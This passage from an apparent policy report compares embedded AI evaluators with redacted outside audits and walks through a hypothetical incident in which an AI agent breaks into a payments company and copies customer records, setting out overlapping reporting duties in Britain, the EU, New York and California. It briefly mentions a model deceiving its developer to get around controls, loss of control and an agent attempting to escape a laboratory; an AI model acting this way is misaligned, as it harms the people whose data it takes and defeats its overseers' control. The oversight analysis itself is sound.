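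Placing an evaluator inside the company would remove much of the delay. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator might notice the model's hacking ability during training, months before the release, when fixing it would be cheaper and nobody had promised customers a date. Regulators would not need to ask the developer for a separate demonstration. The evaluator could also use their access to the company's systems to examine things the developer did not think to mention.

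However, the evaluators can reach the FCA or the MHRA only by publishing, and the developer has some control over what they publish. The redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic covered most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether it would also have worried a bank's regulator. The developers have also chosen which organisations to admit and how much each can see. In September, the president and the heads of the big AI companies signed a joint commitment that encourages outside audits, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

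A government could join these arrangements to one of the four designs with a few sentences in a contract or statute. These would give the evaluators the right to notify a named public body of a serious danger without asking the developer, and would bar the developer from ending their access for doing so. The notice would open a case if the design includes a shared case file, and would at least reach the right official if it includes only a directory. The evaluators would face the same problem as AISI, which is that engineers may speak less freely to someone who can report to the government.

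Six people might be enough for one developer, but most payment and health companies would never have a resident evaluator. Embedded evaluators can report what a model does in the laboratory, but sector regulators would still have to find out what happens once a company connects it to patients' records.

### One incident, several reports

Suppose the developer releases the model anyway and, in spring 2027, an agent running on it breaks into the payments company's systems and copies customers' records. The victims live in Britain, the EU, New York and California. The developer discovers the break-in at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

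If the event counts as a critical safety incident, the developer must report it within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act and within 15 days under California's SB 53, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Counting from discovery, the New York report would be due by nine on Thursday and the California report by Tuesday of the third week. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The payments company would also have to report to the ICO within 72 hours, and the FCA would expect to be notified too.

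The laws also differ in which incidents they cover. The FRONTIER Act would cover stolen model weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Under data protection law, reporting depends on whether the agent exposed personal data. If the agent had broken in without copying any records, the developer might have had to report a loss of control while the payments company had nothing to report to the ICO. If it had accidentally emailed one customer's statement to another, perhaps only the payments company would have had to report.

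With a single portal, the developer would describe the event only once. The portal would send the report to every authority whose law applied and record when each received it. The authorities would all have the same account, so they would notice if a later version differed. The portal could also include questions that reveal duties the developer had overlooked, such as whether any victims live in Illinois, where another state law takes effect in January.

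The portal would not make the laws agree. If one report had to satisfy everyone, the developer would have to file it within 72 hours, when it might know little more than that something had gone wrong. It would be better to let companies file a short notice by the earliest deadline and add to it by the later ones. The portal would also need a gateway for each authority, because New York's officials may not be allowed to see everything a company tells the AI Office. Above all, someone has to read the reports, which would be hard for an office as small as CAISI.

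In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a portal of this kind, a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it would not cover AI incidents. A company would report there once to meet its duties under several laws on data protection, network security and financial resilience, but not the AI Act. The proposal would also extend the deadline for reporting data breaches from 72 to 96 hours. The entry point is in a separate bill from the changes to the AI Act, which the EU had finalised by August, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), so completing those changes did not create the portal. Even if the portal opens as proposed, a frontier developer will still have to report to the AI Office separately.

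The FRONTIER Act would create something closer to a portal for AI. According to Restrepo, developers would report to the under secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The bill would also override new state duties on incident reporting, so a developer might face one federal deadline instead of several state ones. States would lose the ability to ask for information beyond these reports.

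The under secretary would have 180 days to open a confidential reporting channel, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. The public could use it too. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill drops the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. An engineer who told the government that an employer had hidden an incident could be fired for it, so most reports would come from companies that had already decided to disclose incidents.

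Britain is still only considering a reporting duty. On 12 October 2026, ministers said they would look at how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working on how to respond when an AI agent causes a major incident, because such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

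Near misses would again bring testing into conflict with enforcement. An agent that tries to escape a laboratory and fails has harmed nobody, so the developer has little to gain by reporting it and may fear an investigation. The government would probably hear about more near misses if the law barred regulators from fining a company on the basis of a report it made promptly. The law could still allow fines for companies that hide near misses.
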